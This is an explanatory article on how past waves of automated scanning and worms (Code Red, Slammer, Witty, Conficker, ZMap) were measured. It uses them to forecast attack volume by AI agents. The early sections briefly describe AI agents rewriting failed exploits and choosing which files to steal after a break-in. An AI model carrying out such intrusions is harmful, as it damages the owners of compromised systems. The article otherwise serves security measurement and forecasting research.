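# What past waves of automated internet scanning predict about AI agent attack volume

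## How automated attacks work and how their volume is measured

Most attacks on internet-connected machines come from programs that run unattended. A program sends short messages to many addresses, records which ones reply, and tries a known attack on those that do. These programs have come in waves. Worms, which spread from machine to machine without human help, dominated the early 2000s. Scanners that can contact every public IPv4 address in under an hour appeared in 2013, and in 2016 attackers built very large botnets (sets of compromised machines under common control) from home routers and cameras.

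The newest kind of automated attacker is the AI agent, a language model that plans and carries out a series of actions with tools such as a scanner or a command line. Nobody has a long record of attacks by agents, but researchers did measure the earlier waves, and those measurements are the obvious starting point for forecasting how many attacks agents will make. They are also easy to misuse, because people use "attacks" to mean both packets and break-ins, and the counts of the two can differ by many orders of magnitude.

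### From probe to compromise

Every machine on the internet has a numerical address and offers its services on numbered ports: web pages usually on 80 and 443, remote login on 22 (SSH) or 23 (the older, unencrypted Telnet). Scanning means sending probes to many addresses to find machines that answer or are vulnerable. The usual probe is the opening packet of an ordinary connection. *ZMap* (Durumeric, Wustrow and Halderman, 2013), the paper that introduced the best-known fast scanner, describes three possible outcomes. Usually nothing comes back, and the exchange ends after one packet. If there is a machine but the port is closed, the machine sends a refusal. If the port is open, the machine accepts, and the scanner closes the connection and records the address.

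That address now belongs to a known exposed asset, meaning a machine, service or account that anyone on the internet can reach. An exposed asset may not be vulnerable. To find out, an attacker has to connect again and send something, such as a username and password or a malformed web request that triggers a software flaw. Each try is an attempt. An attempt that gives the attacker control or data is a compromise, after which the attacker usually has more to do, such as copying files or moving on to other machines in the same network.

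The waves automated different parts of this sequence. Worms automated all of it, including the step where a newly infected machine starts probing for others, which is why they could grow exponentially. ZMap and similar scanners handle only the probe and the answer. Mirai, the best-known botnet of household devices, automated probing, guessing passwords and installing its own software.

All of these attacks follow a fixed script. The exploit or password list is written in advance, and the script gives up on any machine that responds in an unexpected way. An AI agent can read the unexpected response and choose a different next step. It might look up the software version in an error message, rewrite an exploit that failed, or decide after a break-in which files are worth taking, all of which people used to do. Agentic offensive frameworks are software that lets agents carry out the stages of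 an intrusion this way, and both testers and criminals use them. Agents add much less at the probing stage, because ordinary scanners already do it well and consulting a language model about each of several billion addresses would be slow and expensive.

### How long a sweep takes

Addresses in IPv4, the older and still standard addressing system, are 32 bits long, so there are 2³², or about 4.29 billion, of them. Some are reserved. Richter and Berger (2019), in *Scanning the Scanners*, put the number that are publicly routable at 3.7 billion. ZMap on one ordinary server with a gigabit connection sends 1.4 million probes a second, so a sweep takes

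$$\frac{3.7 \times 10^{9}\ \text{addresses}}{1.4 \times 10^{6}\ \text{probes per second}} \approx 2{,}640\ \text{seconds} \approx 44\ \text{minutes},$$

which is also what Durumeric and colleagues measured. A year later Adrian, Durumeric and colleagues (2014), in *Zippier ZMap*, got the same job down to 4.5 minutes on a ten-gigabit connection.

Each sweep covers only one port, however. There are 65,536 port numbers, and at 44 minutes each, a single server would need about five and a half years to try them all. So attackers pick ports, split the work among machines, or use somebody else's results. Nobody can exhaustively sweep IPv6, the newer system with 128-bit addresses, so scanners there have to work from lists of addresses. The historical record of scanning mostly covers IPv4.

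### Telescopes, honeypots and censuses

A network telescope is a block of unused internet addresses whose incoming traffic researchers record. Nothing legitimate should be sent there, so whatever arrives is suspect, though not all of it is scanning. *The UCSD Network Telescope*, CAIDA's description of the large telescope it runs in San Diego, also lists traffic from mistyped addresses and "backscatter", which consists of replies that victims of flooding attacks send to return addresses the attackers forged.

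The statistics are simple as long as the scanner picks its targets at random. If a telescope holds a fraction *p* of all addresses and a machine sends *r* probes a second, the chance that at least one has landed in the telescope after *T* seconds is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^{rT},$$

and the average wait for the first one is 1/(*rp*). Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2004), in *Network Telescopes*, worked this out for a machine sending 10 probes a second, roughly the pace of the Code Red worm. With 1/256 of the address space, the average wait is 256/10, or 25.6 seconds. Smaller blocks do far worse.

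| Addresses in the telescope | Average wait for the first probe | Wait that catches 95% of such scanners |
|---|---|---|
| 16.8 million (1/256 of IPv4) | 25.6 seconds | 1.3 minutes |
| 65,536 | 1.8 hours | 5.5 hours |
| 256 | 19.4 days | 58 days |
| 1 | over 13 years | over 40 years |

Researchers use the same reasoning to estimate a scanner's total probes. If a telescope with 1/256 of the addresses records a million probes from a random scanner, the scanner sent about 256 million. The right multiplier changes over time, because telescopes are shrinking as IPv4 addresses become valuable. CAIDA's page still describes the San Diego block as about 1/256 of the internet, but Degen, Kempen and colleagues (2026), in *Through a Smaller Lens*, calculate that it now covers 0.254%, or about 1/394. Multiplying by 256 therefore gives an estimate about a third too low. Other telescopes have closed. Ismail,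 Dyer and colleagues, in *Analyzing Unsolicited Internet Traffic*, cite a survey that found 28 telescope projects, of which perhaps 18 are still running.

A conventional network telescope never replies to the traffic it receives. As a result, most connections end before the exploit is sent, and the operator often cannot tell which flaw the sender was targeting (Kallitsis and Stovall, *A Decade's-worth Perspective on Operating a Large Network Telescope*). Many scanners work in two phases, sending a quick probe first and then making a proper connection only to machines that reply. For *Spoki*, Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues (2021) built a telescope that does reply, so that it could record the second phase.

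A honeypot is a decoy system set up to attract and record attacks. *Cloud Watching* (Izhikevich, Tran and colleagues, 2023) used several hundred of them, many rented from cloud providers. On the remote-login ports, some honeypots recorded every username and password that visitors tried. On other ports, they completed the connection and recorded the first message. The study counted a visitor as an attacker only if it tried to log in, bypass a login, or change the state of the service. By that test, 75% of the messages to the standard web port carried no exploit. Even on Telnet, where researchers often treat all traffic as hostile, 34% of the traffic contained no attempt to get past the login.

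So a honeypot can count attempts. It is a poor guide to compromises, since its owner decides how easily it gives way. Small numbers are a problem too. Of four identical decoys in one Singapore data centre, one drew about a thousand times as many sources from a particular network as the others did. (A source is one internet address from which probes or attacks come, which is not the same as one attacker.)

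The remaining instrument is the scanner, which researchers and companies use to count exposed machines. This count provides the denominator that telescopes and honeypots lack. Durumeric and colleagues used ZMap to find 3.4 million devices with known flaws in UPnP, a protocol that home equipment uses to find other devices. Such counts are fairly precise. One probe per address finds about 98% of listening machines, and the count varies by about 3% either way with the time of day.

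Attackers also read these censuses. Censys and Shodan are search engines that publish what their sweeps find, and Izhikevich and colleagues tested their effect by controlling which decoys the two could index. Web decoys at addresses the engines had previously listed received 7.3 times as much malicious traffic per hour as decoys with no such history. This multiple is rough because the first group had only seven addresses and the second had eight. For forecasting, it matters more that an attacker who looks up targets in a search engine does not need to sweep at all, so a telescope records none of the preparation.

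### Packets, sources, attempts, campaigns, compromises

Attack volume is the amount of attack activity in a period. It means little without a unit, because counts of packets, sources and login attempts can move in opposite directions. For example, a rented server that sweeps a single port across the internet once sends 3.7 billion packets from one source and makes no login attempts. If its owner switches to a botnet of 100,000 cameras, each of which probes 1,000 addresses and tries a password wherever it gets an answer, packets fall by about 97%, but sources rise 100,000-fold and login attempts begin.

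Real traffic is nearly this lopsided. In the month that Richter and Berger studied, 423 of the 37.5 million sources sent 28% of all packets, while the 33.6 million least active ones together sent 3%. *Aggressive Internet-Wide Scanners* (Anand, Kallitsis and colleagues, 2023) found a similar imbalance at another telescope, where about 0.1% of scanning addresses account for over 63% of a day's packets. If a few hundred servers went offline, the packet count would drop sharply, but the source count would barely change.

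Source counts also depend on how a scanner is defined. In *A Multi-Cloud View of Internet Background Radiation*, Kempen, Mok and colleagues (2026) varied how many telescope addresses a source must contact within a short window to count as a scanner of hosts. In the San Diego data, raising the threshold from 2 to 25 cut the number of these scanners from over 1.2 million to about 47,000. Some of those sources only moved to another category of scanner, but most of the drop came from the stricter definition.

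A campaign is a set of probes or attempts that belong to one operation. Analysts can't observe campaigns directly, so they infer them by grouping sources. When Richter and Berger merged sources with neighbouring addresses, on the assumption that they were working together, the share of packets attributed to complete sweeps of the internet rose from 27.6% to 37.7%, although the traffic was the same. Compromises can fall to zero while the other measures stay level, because old scripts keep trying a flaw after owners have patched it, for as long as somebody leaves them running.

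### What telescopes miss

Estimating internet-wide scanning from a telescope's traffic assumes that scanners choose their targets at random. Richter and Berger tested how far this assumption holds, using November 2018 firewall logs from 89,000 machines run by Akamai, a company that delivers web content from servers all over the world. Each machine had two public addresses, for a total of 178,000 addresses in about 1,300 networks. Unlike a telescope's addresses, these belonged to live servers within ordinary networks.

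They defined a scan as a run of packets from one source to at least 100 of these addresses with no pause longer than 90 minutes, and found 2.17 million scans. For each partial scan, they then checked whether its packets were spread across the address space in the same proportions as the servers. A random scan should match closely, and more than 99% of the random scans they simulated had a correlation above 0.7. They called scans with a correlation below 0.7 localised.

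Localised scans made up 31.9% of all scans and 29.0% of scan packets. About a third of them touched no more than ten routed blocks of addresses. Two ports associated with serious flaws in home routers, 8291 and 7547, were among the five most common in localised scans. Port 8291 ranked 273rd in the San Diego telescope's data, so an analyst with only the telescope would have had little reason to look at it.

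The 30% figure probably understates targeted activity. A scan confined to one company's network would rarely hit the 100 Akamai addresses needed to count as a scan, and the logs left out the standard web ports. However, "localised" means only that the targets were not a random sample, so a localised scan need not be deliberate or dangerous.

Two more recent studies, both using data from April 2025, found very different overlap between telescopes, partly because their methods differed. Kempen and colleagues compared 336 silent addresses, rented from five cloud providers, with more than ten million addresses in two conventional telescopes. Only 0.60% of the 941,000 scanners appeared in all three. The cloud telescope detected only about 18,400 scanners, so the overlap could not have exceeded 2%. Degen and colleagues compared equal-sized address blocks and counted any source that sent a packet.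 They found that 37.0% of sources reached all three of their telescopes within a single hour.

Kempen and colleagues found that about 37% of the scanners seen by the cloud telescope appeared in neither of the two conventional telescopes. Those scanners favoured encrypted web and mail services and administration pages. Among scanners that appeared in only one of the conventional telescopes, Telnet was the most common target, though it made up only a small share of their scans. This suggests that telescopes measure indiscriminate scanning well but provide little information about attackers who choose their targets, as a capable agent would be expected to do.

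### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often or how strongly something happened in comparable past cases, used as the starting point of a forecast. The past cases chosen as comparable are called the reference class, and choosing them is the hardest part of using a base rate.

Suppose someone putting a new server online in November 2018 wanted to estimate the chance that it would receive more than 6,150 unsolicited packets in a day. They could use either of two reference classes in Richter and Berger's data. Fewer than 5% of the unused addresses in the San Diego telescope received that many, compared with 10% of the Akamai addresses given out to web users. The typical address in either class received a little over 3,000, so choosing the Akamai class would barely change the forecast for a typical day but would at least double the estimated chance of exceeding 6,150. The Akamai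 class is clearly the better match for a public server. AI agents have no such obvious match, because worms, mass scanners, botnets and human intruders each resemble an agent at some stages of an attack and not at others.

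## Internet worms, 2001 to 2008

Every machine a worm infects starts searching for more victims, so the worm's growth follows a simple equation. Researchers tested this equation on several outbreaks between 2001 and 2004. The table compares the three best-measured worms of those years with Conficker, the largest of the decade.

| Worm | Software with the flaw | Time from patch to worm | Machines infected | Early doubling time |
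|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red (July 2001) | Microsoft's IIS web server | 16 days; 23 for the fast version | about 359,000 in a day | 23–26 minutes |
| Slammer (January 2003) | Microsoft's SQL Server database | about 6 months | at least 75,000 | 6–8.5 seconds |
| Witty (March 2004) | Firewalls from Internet Security Systems | 1 day | about 12,000 | 3–4 minutes |
| Conficker (November 2008) | Windows | about 4 weeks | several million | no single figure |

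### Code Red

On 18 June 2001 the security company eEye announced a buffer overflow in Microsoft's IIS web server, a flaw that let an attacker run code on the server by sending it too much data. Microsoft released a patch eight days later. The Code Red worm appeared on 12 July but spread slowly at first. Its author had given the random-number generator a fixed starting value, so every copy worked through the same list of addresses and mostly reached machines that were already infected or immune. A version without this bug began to spread on 19 July. Moore, Shannon and Brown (2002), in *Code-Red*, counted 359,000 infected addresses in less than 14 hours, with up to 2,000 new ones a minute.

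Few of the victims were real web servers. Of the machines active in early August, 55% had no registered name to identify them, 21% were on home broadband or dial-up lines, and only 1.1% were identifiable web, mail or name servers. The number of active machines rose sharply around 8 a.m. local time and fell in the evening, which suggests that many were office desktops whose users didn't know they were running a web server. The networks with the most infected machines belonged to Microsoft.

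The outbreak also showed that counting source addresses can greatly overstate the number of infected computers. Between 2 and 16 August the researchers recorded two million infected addresses, but never more than about 143,000 in any ten minutes. Many internet providers give a machine a new address when it reconnects, so one infected computer could be counted many times. Over the two weeks, the address count was up to 14 times too high.

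A telescope can also miss a new worm altogether. Code Red II, an unrelated program that used the same flaw, began to spread on 4 August. It ran three to six times as many probing threads as Code Red but sent only one probe in eight to a fully random address. It sent the rest to addresses near the infected machine, where similar computers were more likely to be. The total rate of probes at the San Diego telescope did not visibly change.

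Nobody knows who wrote Code Red. The first three machines to probe the telescope were not on the worm's fixed list of targets, so Moore and colleagues believe the author broke into them separately and planted the worm. Two were in the United States and one was in Foshan, China. No evidence ties Chinese hackers to the worm, although it defaced some web pages with the words "Hacked by Chinese".

### The growth equation

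Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, modelled the outbreak with an equation that biologists use for epidemics. Suppose *N* machines on the internet have the flaw, and a fraction *a* of them are infected. Each infected machine sends *s* probes a second to random addresses. A probe has a chance of *N*/2³² of reaching a vulnerable machine, and a chance of 1 − *a* that this machine is not yet infected. All *Na* infected machines together therefore produce new infections at the rate

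$$N\frac{da}{dt} = Na \times s \times \frac{N}{2^{32}} \times (1-a).$$

Dividing by *N* gives

$$\frac{da}{dt} = K a (1-a), \qquad K = \frac{sN}{2^{32}}, \qquad a(t) = \frac{e^{K(t-T)}}{1+e^{K(t-T)}},$$

where *T* is the moment at which half the vulnerable machines are infected. *K* is the number of victims that each infected machine finds per unit of time at the start. While *a* is small, growth is exponential and the infected population doubles every ln 2/*K*, or about 0.69/*K*. Later, more and more probes land on machines that already have the worm, and growth stops when there is nobody left to infect.

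The formula for *K* works well in simulation. For a worm that sends 10 probes a second when 300,000 machines are vulnerable, it gives 2.5 victims an hour, and a fit to the simulated outbreak in the 2002 paper gave 2.6.

Staniford and colleagues fitted *K* = 1.8 an hour to Code Red's probes at one site, and Moore and colleagues fitted 1.6 to the telescope's data. But the measured probing rate of about 11 a second and a population of 359,000 would give 3.3, about twice the fitted values. Part of the gap may arise because the population figure includes every address seen during the day, and fewer machines were probably switched on while the worm was growing.

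Estimating the number of vulnerable machines from *K* is even riskier. When Code Red resumed spreading on 1 August, as programmed, Staniford and colleagues fitted *K* = 0.7 and inferred that slightly under 40% of the vulnerable machines were left. Moore and colleagues, who had been probing 10,000 of the July victims a day, had found only about 32% patched by then. They also counted some 275,000 infected addresses by the end of 1 August, or 77% of July's total. So the equation describes the shape and rough speed of an outbreak, but it is a poor way to count vulnerable machines.

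### Slammer

Slammer exploited a buffer overflow in Microsoft's SQL Server 2000 and its desktop edition. David Litchfield, a security researcher, found the flaw in July 2002, and Microsoft released a patch before the details became public. The worm arrived six months later, on 25 January 2003. In *Inside the Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) estimated that it infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

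Slammer was so fast because the whole attack fitted into one packet of 404 bytes. Code Red had to open a connection to each target and wait for a reply. Most addresses never reply, so its threads spent most of their time waiting. Slammer needed no reply, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its internet connection allowed. Early in the outbreak, infected machines averaged about 4,000 probes a second, and the fastest that researchers observed sent 26,000.

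This gives a second test of the equation. The published doubling time is 8.5 seconds. With 75,000 vulnerable machines, that implies

$$s = \frac{\ln 2}{8.5} \times \frac{2^{32}}{75{,}000} \approx 4{,}700\ \text{probes per second},$$

which is within 20% of the measured average.

The match is probably closer than the data justify. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), a preliminary report, estimates that each infected machine found seven new victims a minute, give or take one, which it equates with doubling every 8.5 seconds. But 8.5 seconds is about 1/*K*, the time in which the number of infected machines grows 2.7-fold. The doubling time for seven victims a minute is 5.9 seconds, and the implied probing rate is then about 6,700 a second. (The 37 minutes often given as Code Red's doubling time appears to contain the same error, and the correct figure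 is 23 to 26 minutes.) The rate could also be lower, because 75,000 is a lower bound on the number of vulnerable machines. With 100,000 vulnerable machines and six victims a minute, the bottom of the estimated range, the implied rate falls to 4,300. The equation is therefore consistent with the Slammer data, but it can't determine the probing rate to better than a factor of two.

Slammer stopped following the growth curve after about three minutes, long before it ran out of vulnerable machines. By then the worm was sending 55 million probes a second across the internet. If 75,000 machines had each kept sending 4,000 a second, the total would have been 300 million. Congestion caused most of the difference, because infected machines on the same network shared one outgoing link and some network equipment crashed under the load.

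Slammer carried no malicious payload, so the network congestion it caused did nearly all the damage. The congestion disrupted Bank of America cash machines and data terminals at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. Many network operators blocked the worm's port within an hour, which was fast for a human response. Blocking the port relieved the congestion but protected almost no machines, because nearly all the vulnerable ones were already infected.

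Less is known about who owned the infected machines than in Code Red's case. About 43% of the infected addresses were in the United States and 12% in South Korea, and the researchers could not determine even a top-level domain for 59%. The worm's author is also unknown. Moore and colleagues judged the programming decent but unremarkable. Much of the code came from someone else's published exploit, and the author made mistakes in the random-number generator when adding to it. As with Code Red, the attacker did not need to be very skilled to cause a very large outbreak.

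### Witty

The Witty worm exploited a flaw in firewall products from Internet Security Systems, so its victims, unusually, had taken trouble over security. eEye and the company announced the flaw, along with fixed versions, on 18 March 2004. The worm started the next evening, so an owner who took two days to install the patch would have been too late. Shannon and Moore (2004), in *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, called this the shortest known gap between disclosure and a worm, though such gaps have since become common.

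The worm started from more than one machine. The San Diego telescope recorded 110 infected machines in the first ten seconds, far more than random probing could have found among 12,000 potential victims. The worm's author must have started with a list of vulnerable machines or with machines already under control. In the growth equation, starting with *h* machines instead of one shortens the time to spread by ln(*h*)/*K*.

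How much this mattered depends on the probing rate, which the telescope data understated. Shannon and Moore estimated that each machine sent 970 packets a second at the peak. At that rate, infections would double every 4.3 minutes and reach 90% of the victims after 42 minutes. The observed outbreak peaked at about 45 minutes. Kumar, Paxson and Weaver (2005), in *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event*, found that the worm had filled the telescope's internet link, which was dropping nearly 30% of the packets. Correcting for the loss shortens the doubling time to about 3 minutes.

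The corrected rate fits Witty's early spread much better. After 1,000 seconds the worm had infected about a third of the ordinary victims it would reach in its first 75 minutes, and the equation gives 31% with the corrected rate and 12% without it. The corrected rate fits the later spread worse. It puts 90% infection too early, at 30 minutes, perhaps because congestion slowed the worm as it had slowed Slammer. Either way, the head start saved the worm's author 20 to 30 minutes.

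Kumar and colleagues reconstructed the random-number generator inside each infected machine from the packets it sent. They found that the generator could never select about 10% of internet addresses as targets, and that the initial attack had specifically targeted a US military base. They also found one source whose packets did not fit the generator. It was almost certainly the machine that launched the worm, and its address belonged to a European consumer internet provider. They passed the address to law enforcement, but an address alone does not identify a person.

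The figure of 12,000 victims is disputed. Shannon and Moore treat it as a maximum, because a machine whose address changed could be counted more than once. Mikko (2004), in *Witty once more*, a post on the security company F-Secure's blog, thought it too low. Witty overwrote random parts of the disk as it ran, so the machines it damaged fastest may have crashed before any telescope detected them. Others sat behind further firewalls that blocked their probes.

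### Conficker

Conficker appeared in November 2008, about four weeks after Microsoft patched the flaw it used in Windows file and printer sharing. Later versions could also spread through USB sticks and by guessing the passwords of other machines on a local network. This let the worm get behind firewalls that would have stopped Slammer. Most victims were ordinary Windows computers in homes, companies and government offices. Estimates of their number range from several million to more than ten million, partly because counting IP addresses was no more reliable than in 2001.

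No single *K* describes the Conficker outbreak, because the simple model assumes one method of spreading and one fixed population. Conficker spread in more than one way, and the population it could infect changed. CAIDA keeps a dataset of three days of Conficker traffic, but a network telescope records only the random probes, so the data doesn't show the worm's spread by USB stick.

Conficker was a botnet as well as a worm. Infected machines regularly checked for new instructions and accepted only those carrying the author's digital signature. Microsoft offered a $250,000 reward for information leading to the author's arrest, but nobody has conclusively established who wrote it. The first version avoided machines with a Ukrainian keyboard layout, which is weak evidence that the author was Ukrainian.

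### What the worms left behind

Code Red's author programmed it to stop spreading at midnight UTC on 19 July, but machines with wrong clocks kept spreading it until it was due to start again in August. It then returned every month. By the time Staniford and colleagues wrote, a single laboratory had received Code Red attacks from 139,000 different addresses. Witty faded much faster because it wrecked the machines it ran on, and half of them were inactive within twelve hours. Conficker lasted longest, and in 2014 its probes were still common enough that researchers had to separate them from other scanning.

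The best record of the general level of scanning comes from the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, which Code Red kept attacking. In *A Brief History of Scanning*, Allman, Paxson and Terrell (2007) examined the laboratory's connection logs for every thirtieth day from June 1994 to December 2006. They classed an outside machine as a scanner if it failed to connect to four or more combinations of address and port, and if these were at least twice as many as the combinations it reached.

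By that definition, there was almost no scanning in 1994. It began to rise markedly in 1998 but came from few machines, and before October 1999 the laboratory recorded more than 30 scanners in a day only once. In 2001, the year of Code Red and Nimda (a worm with at least five ways of spreading), scans came to outnumber legitimate connections, and from then on thousands of machines scanned the laboratory every day. Scanning peaked in early 2004 and had fallen somewhat by the end of 2006, when it still made up over two-thirds of connection attempts but came from just over 1% of the outside machines.

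Individual worms spread and then faded, but scanning as a whole never returned to its old level. Some later scanning came from attackers searching for back doors that the Sasser worm of 2004 had left open. These data come from one laboratory, and the definition misses machines that probed it only a few times, but the increase was far too large for either problem to explain. *Have you SYN me?* (2024), a study of ten years of scanning, reports that a newly connected machine now receives its first unsolicited traffic within seconds.

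### Scoring the 2002 forecast

Staniford and colleagues modeled Code Red and, in August 2002, forecast what a better-designed worm could do. Events since then show fairly clearly how accurate the forecast was.

The most famous prediction in "How to 0wn the Internet in Your Spare Time" was the "Warhol worm", which would infect most vulnerable machines in well under an hour and possibly in less than 15 minutes. It would begin with a prepared list of targets. All its copies would then follow the same shuffled order of the internet's addresses, and a copy that met an already infected machine would jump to a new place in the order to reduce duplicate scanning. Slammer beat 15 minutes five months after the paper was published, but it used very fast random probing instead of either technique. The paper was therefore right about the speed but not the method. Witty, a later worm, did use a starting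 list or something equivalent.

"How to 0wn the Internet in Your Spare Time" (2002) described two kinds of worm that have not appeared. A "flash worm's" author would first collect the addresses of nearly every vulnerable server. Each copy of the worm would then split its part of the list among ten new copies, and seven rounds of this could infect three million servers in under 30 seconds. A slower "contagion worm" would hide in the normal traffic of a file-sharing network and take over some nine million machines in a month. The paper also expected worms that accept signed updates from their authors and worms that capture a million machines or more, and Conficker did both six years later.

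Researchers were impressively accurate about what was possible, but less accurate about what attackers would choose to do. After Slammer, Moore and colleagues wrote that fast worms should be considered a standard tool in an attacker's arsenal. They were right that populations of under 20,000 machines were now at risk, as Witty showed a year later, but fast worms never became standard. About two large network worms appeared each year between 2001 and 2004, counting Code Red II, Nimda, Blaster, Welchia and Sasser along with the three measured above. At that rate, eight more would have appeared by the end of 2008, but there was little on that scale besides Conficker.

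### Why large worms became rare

Better defences are part of the answer. In August 2004 Microsoft released an update to Windows XP that turned on its firewall by default and encouraged users to turn on automatic updates. Home routers were also spreading, and most drop unsolicited incoming connections. In the growth equation, these changes reduce *N*, the number of vulnerable machines that a random probe can reach. If firewalls hide 90% of them, *K* falls by 90% and the doubling time becomes ten times as long. Automatic updates reduce *N* further every day that an attacker waits, whereas in late July 2001 the number of patched Code Red victims rose by only about 1.5% a day, despite heavy news coverage.

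The other part is money. Slammer earned its author nothing, and Witty destroyed the machines it infected. Someone who wants to rent out infected computers, or send spam from them, needs them to keep working and their owners not to notice. Shannon and Moore pointed out in 2004 that a botnet could use any flaw a worm could, far more quietly, and that its operator could give it new functions later. Mirai later combined the two, spreading by random probing like a worm and receiving commands like a botnet.

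How much each cause contributed is uncertain. Scanning at the Berkeley laboratory began to fall in mid-2004, about when the Windows update came out, but Allman and colleagues could only speculate about the reason. They suggested that a few very aggressive worms had inflated the peak, and that scanners had since become more efficient and discreet.

Motive probably mattered more than defences. Conficker infected millions of machines even though firewalls had been on by default for four years and a patch for the flaw it used had been out for a month. The opportunity still existed in May 2017, when the WannaCry worm spread around the world through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months before, this time demanding a ransom.

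## Fast scanning tools since 2013

Code Red probed the internet from hundreds of thousands of infected machines, but since 2013 one rented server has been enough. ZMap sends 1.4 million probes a second, about as many as 127,000 machines infected with Code Red. Masscan, a free scanner built on the same ideas, came out at about the same time.

### How one server covers the internet

Nmap, the standard scanner before 2013, would need an estimated 62.5 days to check a single port across the internet, a rate of about 700 addresses a second. A conventional scanner is slow because it records which addresses it has contacted, waits for each to reply and tries again if none comes. Most addresses never reply, so most of this work is wasted.

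ZMap puts a code in each probe that a genuine reply must return, so it can identify replies without keeping a record of individual probes. It also builds its own packets and bypasses the part of the operating system that normally opens connections.

A scanner with no memory still has to avoid probing the same address twice. The random worms didn't manage this. If a program picks addresses at random and sends as many probes as there are addresses, it misses about 37% of them (1/*e*) and hits many others repeatedly. Going through the addresses in numerical order would miss none, but each network would receive its probes in one burst. ZMap uses a scrambled order that visits every address exactly once. As Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2024), in *Ten Years of ZMap*, explain, the program multiplies the current number by a fixed number *g* and keeps the remainder after dividing by a prime:

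$$x_{i+1} = g\,x_i \bmod (2^{32}+15).$$

The prime is slightly larger than the number of IPv4 addresses. With a suitable *g*, the sequence runs through every whole number from 1 to 2³² + 14 before it repeats. With the prime 7 and *g* = 3, for example, it goes 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and back to 1. ZMap treats each number as an address, skips the few that are too large or off limits, and has to store only its starting point and current position. About a billion values of *g* work, so each scan can have its own order. An operator can share a scan among several machines by giving each an equal stretch of the sequence.

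Cutting a sweep from 62.5 days to 44 minutes reduces the machine time per address by a factor of about 2,000. If a suitable server rents for $100 a month, one sweep costs about ten cents, and a dollar buys 36 billion probes. Scanning was already cheap for anyone with a botnet. Even at a somewhat higher rent, it is now practically free for everybody, so nearly all the cost of an attack lies in the later steps.

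Scanners also face few consequences when they are noticed. By February 2014, ZMap's developers had scanned the internet 390 times on the port used for encrypted web traffic, all from one block of addresses at the University of Michigan. *An Internet-Wide View of Internet-Wide Scanning* (Durumeric, Bailey and Halderman, 2014) reports that networks holding just 0.05% of public addresses were blocking them.

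The tools have limits. Some network equipment answers for machines that aren't running any services, so a scan produces only a list of possible services. Many services also use unexpected ports, and only 3% of web services are on port 80. Masscan finds noticeably fewer machines than ZMap, probably because it scrambles the order of addresses in a biased way. These limits don't hinder attackers much, because they can find victims without a complete list.

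### From a few big scans to a third of the traffic

By January 2014, only some scanners had switched to the new tools. That month Durumeric and colleagues recorded 10.8 million scans at a telescope run by Merit Network in Michigan, over 40% of them probably from Conficker. Most scans that covered at least a tenth of the address space used neither ZMap nor Masscan. Of the 614 that covered more than half of it, 133 already used ZMap and 21 used Masscan. People rarely ran the new tools at full speed. Over 70% of ZMap and Masscan scans ran below 10 megabits a second, a hundredth of what a gigabit connection allows.

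In the first quarter of 2024, ZMap traffic made up 35.4% of all internet-wide TCP scan packets at Merit's telescope, which by then was much smaller. (TCP is the protocol that web pages and remote logins normally use.) ZMap's share has clearly grown since 2014, mostly after 2020, but the figures for the two years are hard to compare because the 2014 figure is a share of the largest scans and the 2024 figure is a share of packets.

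Security companies were responsible for much of this growth. None of the 100 networks that sent the most ZMap traffic belonged to a university. Google's cloud sent the most, mainly because the security company Palo Alto Networks uses it to look for its customers' exposed machines. ZMap accounted for 66% of scan packets from the United States and less than 0.5% of those from Russia. Attackers also use ZMap, and some built it into variants of the Mirai and Medusa botnet malware between 2021 and 2023.

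The 35.4% is a minimum. For years ZMap wrote the number 54321 into an identification field of every packet, and researchers use this number to recognise its traffic. Forks (modified copies) that leave it out are not counted. In early 2024 ZMap's developers switched to random numbers by default, so a later fall in ZMap's measured share may only mean that people have updated their software.

*Have you SYN me?*, a ten-year study by Harm Griffioen and colleagues, found that Masscan sent 81% of the scan packets reaching its network telescope around 2020. But in a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *The Good, the Bad, and the Scanned*, Koursiounis (2024) found Masscan's mark in less than 0.07% of telescope traffic in both June 2023 and February 2024. People may have stopped using Masscan or hidden their use of it, and the packets alone don't show which. Any count of AI agents that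 relies on a recognisable mark in their traffic will have the same weakness.

### Ten years at one telescope

*Have you SYN me?* used the same telescope, with about 71,500 addresses on average, for one to two months of each year from 2015 to 2024. It counted a scan when one source reached at least 100 of these addresses at an estimated rate of at least 100 probes a second across the internet. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

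| Year | Scan packets per day | Scans per month | Packets per scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 11 million | 33,000 | 10,000 |
| 2017 | 45 million | 252,000 | 5,400 |
| 2018 | 133 million | 137,000 | 29,000 |
| 2020 | 283 million | 222,000 | 38,000 |
| 2022 | 285 million | 777,000 | 11,000 |
| 2023 | 402 million | 727,000 | 17,000 |
| 2024 | 345 million | 1.3 million | 8,000 |

The main result is a 30-fold rise in packets, but nearly all of it happened by 2020. Traffic grew by about 90% a year in the five years to 2020 and by about 5% a year in the next four. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend in 2020 would have predicted 3.8 billion packets a day in 2024, eleven times the actual figure.

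The number of scans rose 39-fold, more than traffic did. Average scan speed stayed flat or fell while internet connections improved, although the 100 fastest scans got faster. Most operators seem to limit their scanners' speed. The study's abstract is therefore right that speed did not keep pace with traffic, but wrong that the number of scans didn't either.

Some of that increase probably comes from how scans are counted. Each source is counted separately, so a scan split among ten servers is counted as ten scans. Between 2023 and 2024, the number of machines running ZMap scans rose from 25,809 to 41,038 while the number of packets they sent fell, which is consistent with operators splitting their scans.

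The study's overall totals are less reliable than its yearly figures. It reports 750 million scans, which it calls campaigns, and 45 billion packets. That averages 60 packets per campaign, but the study defines a campaign as reaching at least 100 addresses. The monthly counts also add up to only about 8 million scans at most. The growth figures leave out Telnet, the port that Mirai mainly probed, because the network hosting the telescope has blocked it since Mirai appeared.

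Scanners have spread out over all 65,536 ports, so the share of packets sent to remote login (SSH) and the two main web ports fell from 31% in 2015 to 4.5% in 2024. Scanning still jumps when somebody discloses a flaw, as it did after Heartbleed in 2014, but researchers who studied ten such surges found that the extra scanning faded within weeks.

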